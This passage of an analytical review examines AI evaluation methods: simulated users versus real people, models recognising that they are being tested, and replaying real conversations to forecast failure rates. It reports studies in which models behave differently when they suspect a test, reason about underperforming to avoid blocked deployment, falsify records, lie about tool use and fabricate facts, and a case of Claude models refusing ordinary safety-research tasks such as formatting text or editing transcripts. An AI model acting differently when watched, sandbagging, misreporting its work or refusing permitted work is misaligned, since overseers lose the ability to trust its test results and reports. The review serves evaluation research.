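$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\bigl(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\bigr)$$

The four D terms measure how closely the simulator matches people on the four kinds of behaviour above. The score for each behaviour, such as politeness, is 200 times the smaller of the simulator's rate and people's rate, divided by the sum of the two. GPT-4o's politeness therefore scores 200 × 15.3 ÷ (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100. ECE is the calibration error, written as a fraction. Eval measures how closely the simulator's answers to a post-conversation survey match people's.

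The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when Zhou and colleagues compared the batches with one another, so 92.7 is a more realistic ceiling than 100. But the index poorly predicts which simulator gives the right success rates.

| Who plays the customer | Index | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 92.7 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 17.2 |
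| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.1 | 33.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 8.1 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest index scores of the 31 models, yet the agent's success rates with it are as close to those with people as the rates with one batch of people are to those with another. With 31 models, one may do this well partly by luck, but two others had errors below 9 points. These errors are also less prone to regression to the mean than those Seshadri and colleagues reported, because Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks by the agent's average success with all the simulators. A simulator can apparently write very differently from people and still make the tasks about as hard as people do. The calibration error is the relevant part of the index for forecasting a success rate.

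Even a correct τ-bench score wouldn't measure whether customers were satisfied. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as successes. The program may be right in some of these cases, since a customer may not notice that the agent changed the wrong order.

### People who play customers

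In both studies, recruited participants played customers. They had no orders or flights of their own and followed written instructions, as the simulated customers did. The studies therefore measure the difference between a model and a person following the same script, but not the further difference between following a script and having a real need.

Real customers know what they bought and lose money if the agent gets it wrong, so they may check its work more carefully than study participants do. But they don't have written instructions saying what they want and what they would accept instead. These differences could change the results in either direction. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 screen the human conversations and kept only those in which it judged that the participant had followed the instructions and answered the survey conscientiously. This probably removed careless participants,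 and perhaps some of the confusion that real customers bring.

Neither study tested more than one agent with people. The studies can therefore show whether an absolute success rate carries over from simulated customers to people, but not whether the ranking of agents does. This means a developer can't learn from them whether a simulator would correctly show that a new agent is better than the old one. Zhou and colleagues repeated the simulations with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found that the ranking of the simulators by how lifelike they are largely held, but that ranking doesn't show which agent is better.

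### Medical advice

The gap can be much larger when the user has to act on what the model says. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Each person read one or two of ten medical scenarios, imagined being the patient, and chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They also named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

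One group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search. The other three could each consult one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient.

| Who answers | Names a relevant condition | Chooses the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
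| Simulated patient with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better at choosing the level of care than people without one, and they were worse at naming conditions. Simulated patients chose the level of care about as well as the models did alone, so the simulation missed almost all of the difficulty people had.

Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations with people, well below their rate when given the full scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that contained only part of the necessary information. People also failed to pick out the right suggestions. The models offered 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and the conditions that people listed at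 the end were hardly more accurate.

A simulated patient also varies too little, so ten runs with the same prompt are more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people. Bean and colleagues ran ten simulated conversations for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. In 26 combinations, the simulated patient chose the right level of care in all ten conversations or in none.

The simulated scores were also poor predictors of which scenarios people would find hard. For the level of care, the slopes of the regression lines between simulated and human scores were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the three models. A slope of 0.33 means if simulated patients do 30 points better on one scenario than on another, people would be expected to do about 10 points better. For naming conditions, the slopes were close to zero or negative. With only ten scenarios, these estimates are all uncertain.

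The trial is the only one of the three studies in which people used several models. Command R+ was the least likely of the three models to name a relevant condition when it worked alone (90.8%) but the most likely to mention one in conversation (73.2%). The differences between the models in conversation are small enough to be chance, but they don't support the ranking from the models working alone.

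Bean and colleagues collected the human data in 2024, and the three models they tested are now old. They say it's unclear whether better models would do better with real users or only widen the gap. The participants were also not ill, so the trial doesn't show how people who are frightened would use a model. A patient who feels the symptoms may describe them differently from someone who has read about them.

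### Could one constant correct the gap?

The simplest correction would multiply every simulated success rate by the same number. The studies imply quite different numbers.

| Comparison | Simulated users | People | People ÷ simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop tasks, Standard American English | 50.0% | 50.6% | 1.01 |
| Shop tasks, African American Vernacular English | 50.0% | 39.4% | 0.79 |
| Shop tasks at the 60% level, US | 60.0% | 39.0% | 0.65 |
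| Shop tasks at the 0% level, US | 0.0% | 30.8% | undefined |
| τ-bench with the most lenient simulator | 77.8% | 63.6% | 0.82 |
| Medical scenarios, level of care | 57.3% | under 44.2% | under 0.77 |
| Medical scenarios, conditions | 60.7% | under 34.5% | under 0.57 |

A single constant can't correct all of these gaps. Multiplying can't turn 0% into 30.8%, and adding a constant doesn't work because some simulated rates are too low and others too high. In the medical trial, the same conversations would need different factors for the level of care and the conditions. The right factor also depends on the simulator, since the specially trained ones in the study by Zhou and colleagues would need a factor above 1.

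A constant could still correct the average for one agent, one simulator, one set of tasks and one group of users. But a developer can only learn it by testing with people, and has no guarantee that it will hold for the next agent. Zhou and colleagues suggest running the broad comparison with simulators and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easier and harder cases. (Statistical ways to combine the two kinds of trial belong with correction factors, which come later.)

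### Can developers build better simulated users?

A newer or more capable model doesn't necessarily simulate users better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 on the User-Sim Index, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

Describing human behaviour in the prompt is also not enough. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On a set of 50 tasks, it became less polite, as intended, but it now expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports that on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, giving a simulator a persona can make its behaviour more human while moving its success rates further from people's.

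Changing the simulated user's prompt can also lower the calibration error for one group and raise it for another. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite, the error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer a local name and home city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points but increased it for Kenyans by 8.6 points. Some of these changes are probably noise, because the researchers re-sorted the tasks each time.

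Training a model specifically to play users looks more promising. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports a calibration error of 6.9 points on τ-bench for a trained simulator with 9 billion parameters, against 18.8 for GPT-5.5. An error of 6.9 points is about as large as the difference Zhou and colleagues found between batches of people, though the two experiments may not be fully comparable.

If assistants do worse with a trained simulator, that doesn't by itself show that the simulator is more realistic. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that Naous and colleagues trained models on real users' conversations and found that assistants did substantially worse with them. The survey takes this as a sign that such simulators expose weaknesses that overly cooperative ones hide. This may be right, but agents also did worse with UserLM-8B, a simulator of this kind, in the study by Zhou and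 colleagues, and UserLM-8B sometimes dropped the customer role and introduced itself as a customer-service agent. An agent's failure with such a simulator may not reflect a weakness that would matter to people.

Some simulators try to reproduce a specific way in which people differ from models. People learn from the explanations they ask for, so *KnowSim* (2026) updates the simulated user's knowledge after each turn. The paper tests whether the simulator ranks different conditions in the same order as people do, which is what a developer needs to know when choosing between two versions of a product.

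Whether a simulator seems good enough depends on the measure, and some common measures miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults, such as changing the user's goal or telling the simulated user to accept broken work. Three existing sets of measures detected six, five and six of the faults. None detected when the simulated user favoured one agent over the others, although this changed the agents' ranking. The researchers' own new set of measures detected all ten, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because they also chose the faults.

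They then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on things like web apps and games. The simulator whose ranking of the agents came closest to a reference ranking wasn't the one that behaved most like the original users. A developer who wants to know which of two agents is better should therefore choose a simulator for how well it reproduces known rankings, even if another one behaves more like real users.

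## Does it matter that models can recognise a test?

Simulated users write more politely and completely than real people do, and a model might recognise from this that it is being tested. If it then behaves differently from usual, the failure rate measured in the test will be wrong for real use, even if the tasks are exactly the ones users bring.

A model may be able to tell a test from real use when asked. It may also write, without being asked, that it is in a test as it reasons before answering. Neither affects the failure rate unless recognising the test changes how the model acts.

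Suppose that the test and real use consist of the same tasks. The model takes a share a_Q of the tasks for tests when it meets them in the evaluation, and a share a_P when it meets them in deployment. It fails at the rate f_aware on tasks it takes for tests and f_unaware on the others. Then

$$R_Q - R_P = (a_Q - a_P)\,(f_{\text{aware}} - f_{\text{unaware}})$$

Suppose a model fails on 2% of the tasks it thinks are tests and 4% of the rest. If it recognises every test and wrongly suspects a test in 5% of real use, it will fail 2% of the time in testing and 3.9% of the time in deployment. The two rates would be equal if recognising a test made no difference to the model's behaviour, however good it was at spotting tests, or if it suspected a test equally often in both settings.

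### GPT-5.2 in tests and in real use

Williams and colleagues measured recognition and comment for GPT-5.2 in production, in replayed conversations and in several existing tests. To measure recognition, they gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from real traffic or an evaluation. To measure comment, they had a monitor search the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended rather than how capable it is. Another monitor looked for metagaming, or reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task as described.

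| Source of transcripts | Classed as a test when asked | States that it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests (deception and sabotage) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests (cheating on a task) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
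| MonorepoBench (programming) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (question answering) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The detector's reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In most of the production conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments. The detector therefore seems to measure, in part, how much a transcript looks like an exam. It also judged each transcript afterwards, when asked directly, so its verdict doesn't show that the model thought about being tested while it was working.

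GPT-5.2 said it was in an alignment test in 26.80% of the scheming transcripts, but most of those statements come from one test, which checks whether the model sabotages safety evaluations. That test supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts, and the rate in it was 43.68%. In the other fourteen scheming tests combined, the rate was about 2%, and in eight of them the monitor found no such statements. The detector still classed almost every transcript from those eight as a test.

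### Why do capability tests draw no comment?

The detector recognised nearly all the programming and mathematics tests, yet GPT-5.2 never said while taking them that it was in an alignment test. Williams and colleagues say only that they expected this. The definition is probably part of the explanation, because a model that thinks "this is a competition problem" has recognised a test but not an alignment test.

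Results for another model, Qwen3.5-27B, support this. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, separately counted how often the model remarked that it was looking at a test question and how often it suggested that someone meant to evaluate its behaviour. On three capability benchmarks, it made the first kind of remark in 34.5% to 44.5% of responses and the second in at most 2.5%. On the harmful requests in HarmBench, the figures were 0.5% and 14.0%.

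A model may also have little reason to mention testing when being tested doesn't change what it should do. The answer to a mathematics problem is the same whether or not anyone is grading it. In March 2026, OpenAI published a post on metagaming in an early version of its o3 model that had not yet had any safety training. In one setup, OpenAI told the model that it was being evaluated and that a score above a threshold would block its deployment. In a second setup, a score below the threshold would block it. As training went on, the model's reasoning about being evaluated increased in the first setup, where it had a reason to do badly on purpose, but not in the second.

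Despite the zeros in the table, the monitor found metagaming in 29.06% of GPT-5.2's SWE-Bench transcripts, so the model didn't ignore grading. Some of this may be a normal part of the work, since programmers also think about the checks their code will have to pass.

### What a model says is a lower bound

Developers usually report stated awareness in their system cards, since they can measure it by searching the model's reasoning. But stated awareness can fall while recognition rises. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the institute asked after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet the rate at which the model mentioned, unprompted, that it was being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who saw only the rates of unprompted mentions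 would conclude that the tests had become harder to recognise.

The early version of o3 changed in the opposite way. During training on capabilities, the share of its alignment-test responses that described the situation as an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Its ability to tell tests from real use when asked did not improve significantly, so the rise apparently reflects a greater tendency to mention tests.

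The count also depends on how much of the reasoning a tester can read. *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear signs of evaluation awareness in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's raw reasoning, but in only 2.6% of summaries of that reasoning. A rate of zero may mean only that the tester couldn't see the reasoning.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for recognition inside the model, using probes on six open models to separate benchmark prompts from real conversations. Every model had a layer at which the AUROC was above 0.7, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no stated awareness of being tested. The probe also poorly predicted which prompts would draw such a statement. For four of the six models, its correlation with stated awareness was no stronger than that of a random direction in the model's activations. A probe like this may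 partly detect topic, because benchmark questions and ordinary chats are about different things.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

The monitors that read GPT-5.2's reasoning also rated how much metagaming affected its decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 50.5 in the scheming tests and 0.08 in production, mostly because metagaming occurred far more often in the tests. If transcripts without metagaming scored zero, those with it would average about 82 in the scheming tests and 67 in production. But these ratings are a monitor's interpretation of why the model acted as it did. Causal evidence requires researchers to change the model's awareness and measure how its behaviour changes.

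In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found passages in which three open models reasoned about being tested, and trained a probe to distinguish the activations on these passages from those on others. They then edited the models' weights to strengthen or weaken the pattern the probe had found, a technique known as steering. The edits changed the models' stated awareness of being tested as intended. For QwQ-32B on HarmBench, strengthening the pattern raised stated awareness from 22.9% to 54.7%, and weakening it reduced stated awareness to zero.

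They gave the steered models about 150 harmful tasks, such as using a document tool to forge a Stanford University transcript. They counted a model as complying if it filled in the tool call.

| Model | Awareness lowered | No steering | Awareness raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |

Awareness of being tested can make a model look better or worse than it is. QwQ and Distill-Qwen complied less when they were less aware of being tested, so an ordinary test would make them look worse than they are, by a factor of about 1.3. Qwen3 complied 2.1 times as often when its awareness was lowered, so a test would make it look better than it is.

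The ranking also changes when steering lowers the models' awareness that they are being tested. Qwen3 is safer than QwQ without steering, but clearly less safe with it. If recognising a test affects models differently, a test they all recognise can rank them in the wrong order.

A model that suspects a test may refuse because someone seems to be checking, or comply because nothing real seems to be at stake. All three models complied more often when the tasks named "Test University" instead of a real university (69.7% against 36.2% for QwQ), which fits the second explanation. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that models that frame a situation as a test of capabilities are more likely to comply, and argues that a single total for evaluation awareness hides such differences.

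The exact sizes of these effects are open to doubt. Steering can change more than awareness, and Qwen3 complied more both when its awareness was lowered and when it was raised, although the 2-point rise in the second case may be chance. Abdelnabi and Salem also found no significant change in how often the models complied with harmful requests for a written answer, possibly because the grader was unreliable on partial compliance. When OpenAI steered o3, it took more or fewer misaligned actions depending on the test, and in some cases steering in either direction removed them. OpenAI takes this as a sign that "evaluation versus deployment" is the wrong concept for describing what o3 was reasoning about.

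Another method is to edit the model's reasoning. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI added or removed passages in which a model reasoned about being evaluated. OpenAI later wrote that such reasoning causally influenced how often o3 misbehaved, but did not give the size of the effect. Donnelly and colleagues also cite work by Knecht and colleagues, who made similar edits in open models and found at most small effects on the models' answers. There is therefore good evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, but no typical effect size that a developer could use to correct a score.

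Without an experiment, it can be hard to tell even whether recognising a test makes a model behave better or worse. OpenAI compared the early version of o3 with the released one. In a test of whether the model falsifies records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. The model had safety training between the two versions, so the changes in behaviour may have had nothing to do with recognition.

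A simple check is to drop every response in which the model mentions a test and recalculate the result. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) did this when comparing cues from the user with cues from a tool. The gap remained, and for one model, Kimi K2.6, it grew from 0.215 to 0.241. The check misses responses in which the model recognises a test but doesn't say so, and the responses left after filtering may not be typical.

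Changes in how often models recognise tests also make it harder to compare one model with the next. In the earlier example, a model fails on 2% of tasks it thinks are tests and 4% of the rest. If the old version recognises half the tests and the new one recognises all of them, the failure rate on the tests falls from 3% to 2%. If both versions suspect a test in 5% of real use, the failure rate there stays the same.

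This concern has already affected decisions about what to publish. Heidari and colleagues describe a case from a 2026 Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a new model because the model mentioned being evaluated so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a model might behave differently in tests. One is fragility, where the model has learned to respond to accidental features of tests. The other is strategy, where it uses those features to pursue different aims in different places. The paper points out that the two look the same within a test. Strategy would be much more worrying, but a test score can't show which of them is at work.

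### Making tests more realistic

Recognition may distort a score by an unknown amount, so an obvious remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's attempt to do this when testing whether models would sabotage safety research if they worked as assistants inside an AI company. The team started from Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's tool calls. Petri's scenarios were often unrealistic, with suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results, so the team rebuilt the setting to match Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, including its tools and the way it manages long conversations.

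To check the result, they summarised tasks from the institute's own use of Claude Code and ran them in the simulation. They then showed models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which was more likely to be an evaluation. Most models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

Models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real transcripts, often citing how unusually sensitive and high-stakes the situations were. With reasoning switched on, the pre-release Opus 4.5 said unprompted that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. These figures are averages over several versions of each conversation, because the program playing the user could go back and try again if the model became suspicious. Counting only the final version would give a lower rate.

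Souly and colleagues distinguish recognition caused by the environment, such as a fake tool result, from recognition caused by the task. Better simulation can reduce the first but may not affect the second, since a request to retrain a model's values is unusual wherever it appears. They argue that recognition caused by the task matters less than it seems to, because the model would also be suspicious if the same tasks occurred in deployment, so the results would still be representative. In the formula above, a_Q and a_P would then be equal.

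That argument depends on the tasks actually occurring in deployment, but it's a good reason to measure how often models suggest they are being evaluated, both in tests and in deployment. In 9.5% of its responses to real conversations from WildChat, Qwen3.5-27B suggested that someone was evaluating it, compared with 14.0% on HarmBench. The 4.5-point difference is a better measure of possible bias than the 14.0% alone.

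Replaying real conversations avoids most artificial cues, which is why the replay figures for GPT-5.2 are so close to those from production. Replay is harder when the model uses tools, because the files and services from the original conversation may have changed. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tool results for about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. Another model then judged which of two continuations was real. At first, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

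### Is a test that no model recognises representative?

Even a test that a model can't recognise may forecast real use poorly, as Williams and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4 show. Stated awareness of being tested was nearly the same in replay and in production, at 2.7 and 2.2 per 100,000 responses. But the replay forecast was far too low for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the production rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute the error mainly to differences between the replay software and the live product, which could change GPT-5.4's behaviour even if it didn't notice them.

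A test can also look real but have the wrong mix of inputs. For example, it could consist of real conversations but include only English ones. Similarly, models couldn't tell the AISI simulation from the institute's own use of Claude Code, but that use is a narrow sample of what programmers do.

A test result can still be informative when the model recognises the test. In the AISI scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. Souly and colleagues then met the same behaviour in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to format some text that described the test scenarios, and another time it at first refused to edit transcripts for an experiment on evaluation awareness. Two anecdotes can't establish a rate, but they show that Sonnet 4.5 also refused outside tests, which suggests that it didn't refuse in the scenarios only because they looked like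 tests.

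## How well does replaying real conversations forecast failure rates?

Replay starts from past user conversations, so its inputs should be close to what a new model will receive after release. Developers can check its forecasts by counting the same failures once the model is in use. Williams and colleagues, who call this method deployment simulation, made and checked such forecasts with traffic from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

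### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure goes like this:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep the prefix that ends with each one.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in software as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has been tracking.
4. Write grading instructions for every kind of failure, old and new, and then stop changing them.
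5. Count the failures in the replayed replies. Their share of all replies is the forecast.
6. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare.

Williams and colleagues write X→Y when model X replies to prefixes from model Y's deployment. In 5.4→5.2, for example, GPT-5.4 answers messages that people sent to GPT-5.2. The failure rate in 5.4→5.2 is the forecast for GPT-5.4.

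A prefix also contains the old model's replies, so GPT-5.4 often has to continue a conversation that GPT-5.2 began. Because the new model writes only one reply, replay can't show how users would have reacted to it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 come from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four are "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern harmful content or harmful treatment of the user, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern dishonest or evasive behaviour, such as inventing the results of a tool.

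The sample includes only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, OpenAI's own employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, and the API, through which other companies build products on the models. Both the forecasts and the production rates have these gaps, so even a perfect match between them wouldn't show how often GPT-5.4 fails in another company's product. People may also use temporary chats for requests they don't want stored, and those requests could have a different failure rate.

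### Does replay get the direction right?

To forecast whether a failure will become more or less common, Williams and colleagues compare a replay of the old model with a replay of the new one. This comparison can still show the correct direction of change if the replay software makes both models look better than they are. For example, replay estimated that hateful content would appear in 14.3 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4. The production rates were 17.8 and 39.0, so replay underestimated both rates but correctly predicted a rise.

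They compared these forecasts with those a developer would get from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which cover nine of the 20 kinds of failure. Across three model changes (GPT-5 to 5.1, 5.1 to 5.2, and 5.2 to 5.4), that gives 27 cases.

| Change in the production rate | Cases | Replay correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5× | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5× | 14 | 8 | 9 |
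| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

For small changes, neither method did much better than chance. Some of these changes hardly matter, such as the fall in self-harm failures from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

For large changes, replay's lead comes from five cases, three on extremism and two on help with violent crime. In the extremism cases, every model had a 0.0% failure rate on the Challenging Prompts, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as a wrong answer. This is fair from the developer's point of view, since extremist content became about 18 times as common with GPT-5.1 and the test didn't predict the increase. But the ties show only that a test can't detect a change when no model fails it. In the ten large changes where the Challenging Prompts predicted a rise or a fall, they were right seven times and replay was right nine times.

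The 27 cases are also not independent, so the table contains less evidence than 27 separate forecasts would. For GPT-5.2, replay forecast lower failure rates in all nine categories, and the rates fell in six. A single cause, such as a generally stricter model or a software fault, could move all nine replay rates together.

When Williams and colleagues included the failures that the Challenging Prompts don't cover, replay correctly predicted whether the failure rate would rise or fall in 84% of the cases where the production rate changed by at least 1.5×. Each case involves two models, so predicting the direction correctly means ranking the two correctly. They don't report how well replay would rank several models at once, or models from different developers.

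It also doesn't compare replay with synthetic prompts. The Challenging Prompts also come from real users, so the result of 12 against 7 compares a representative sample of real prompts with a deliberately difficult one. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* calls the Challenging Prompts "standard tests", which readers could take to mean synthetic ones. Williams and colleagues argue that the Challenging Prompts should predict production rates about as well as synthetic prompts would, since they at least come from production. That's plausible, but they didn't test it.

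### How close are the forecast rates?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the study, reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5×. The largest errors are roughly ten times as big.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and production rates across 60 forecasts covering 20 kinds of failure in three releases. They calculated it on the logarithms of the rates, so that rare failures count as much as common ones.

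Much of the high correlation arises because some failures are always far more common than others. In GPT-5.4's traffic, the rates ranged from 2.2 per 100,000 for stated evaluation awareness to 322.3 for fabricated facts, where the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates that it isn't. Any forecast that puts fabricated facts near the top and extremism near the bottom will correlate highly with the actual rates.

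A useful comparison is the no-change forecast, which assumes that the new model will fail as often as the old one did in production. On the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for the no-change forecast, and the median error is about 1.5× for both.

The two forecasts make different mistakes, though. This table shows some of the largest differences, in failures per 100,000 responses:

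| Failure | No-change forecast (GPT-5.2 in production) | Replay forecast | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

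By replaying real conversations, OpenAI would have predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the predicted rate was almost exactly right. But OpenAI would also have expected fabricated facts to become much rarer, when they actually became slightly more common.

### Does replay beat the no-change forecast?

Williams and colleagues predicted in advance that it would. To test this, they scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of failures. If a forecast says that a failure has probability p, and the failure occurs K times in N responses, the score is

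$$L(p) = -\frac{1}{N}\Bigl(K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\Bigr)$$

A lower score is better. They took the difference between the two forecasts' scores for each kind of failure and averaged the differences. The p-value is the share of all possible ways to flip the signs of those differences in which replay would do at least as well as it actually did.

Replay scored better than the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 failures, but its average score was slightly worse. The study provides no evidence that replay is more accurate overall (p = 0.66).

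A few common failures largely determine that average. For a rare failure with true rate q, the extra penalty for forecasting p is approximately

$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} - q + p$$

For a given multiplicative error, this penalty is proportional to q. Fabricated facts are nine times as common as calculator hacking, so replay's 2.5× error on them draws a penalty about 1.4 times as large as its 21× error on calculator hacking. Compared with the no-change forecast, replay's loss on fabricated facts almost cancels its gain on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference. Because the result depends so heavily on three failures, the test can't show that replay is worse either.

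Replay looks better if we consider only the failures whose rates changed by at least 1.5×. Its multiplicative error was smaller than that of the no-change forecast for eight of those 11 failures, but for only three of the nine others. However, selecting failures this way favours replay, because the no-change forecast's error is the size of the change, so it has its largest errors on the failures that changed most. A developer also can't make this selection before release, because nobody knows yet which rates will change.

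Still, OpenAI has a point that large changes are the most important to forecast. A developer relying on the no-change forecast would never get a warning. Replay sometimes provides one, but it also produces some false alarms and some false reassurance. Whether replay is worthwhile depends on how the developer would act on its forecasts. Looking more closely at a suspicious category takes little effort, whereas delaying a release because of a false alarm could be expensive.

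The no-change forecast also has the advantage of coming from the live product, so it can't contain errors from imperfect replay software. Williams and colleagues explain their result partly by this and partly by the fact that GPT-5.4 fails about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories.

### Which predictions came before the results?

Williams and colleagues preregistered their forecasts for GPT-5.4, filing the forecasts and the rules for judging them before they saw the results. Their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

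They filed the first version on 6 March 2026, which they say was before the release. The dates they give for the production sample imply a release on 5 March, the day before that filing, but the sample doesn't begin until 12 March. After the release, they made the replay software more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. They kept the same failures, measurement period, scoring and statistical tests. They say nobody on the team looked at the production results until 21 April.

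After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes in the figures for the competing forecasts, both of which had made replay look better than it was. One was in the calculation that turns Challenging Prompts scores into production rates (covered later, under correction factors). The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

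Williams and colleagues report the results at all three stages:

| Forecasts | Better than no change | p | Better than Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed on 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Revised on 20 April, results not yet seen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the results | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The last p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say the result should not count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The first forecasts, the only ones OpenAI says it filed before release, didn't beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin.

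The results against the Challenging Prompts are also fragile because they involve only nine failures. A sign-flip test on nine failures has only 512 possible sign combinations, and the correction raised p from 3/512 (about 0.006) to 24/512 (about 0.047).

To its credit, the team published all of this, including corrections that hurt its own method. Summaries of the study are less careful. OpenAI's announcement says the GPT-5.4 predictions were preregistered but doesn't mention the revision after release. It claims an advantage over the no-change forecast only for failures whose rates changed a lot, but omits that replay had no advantage overall. The Decoder leaves out the no-change forecast.

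### Wrong software or wrong conversations?

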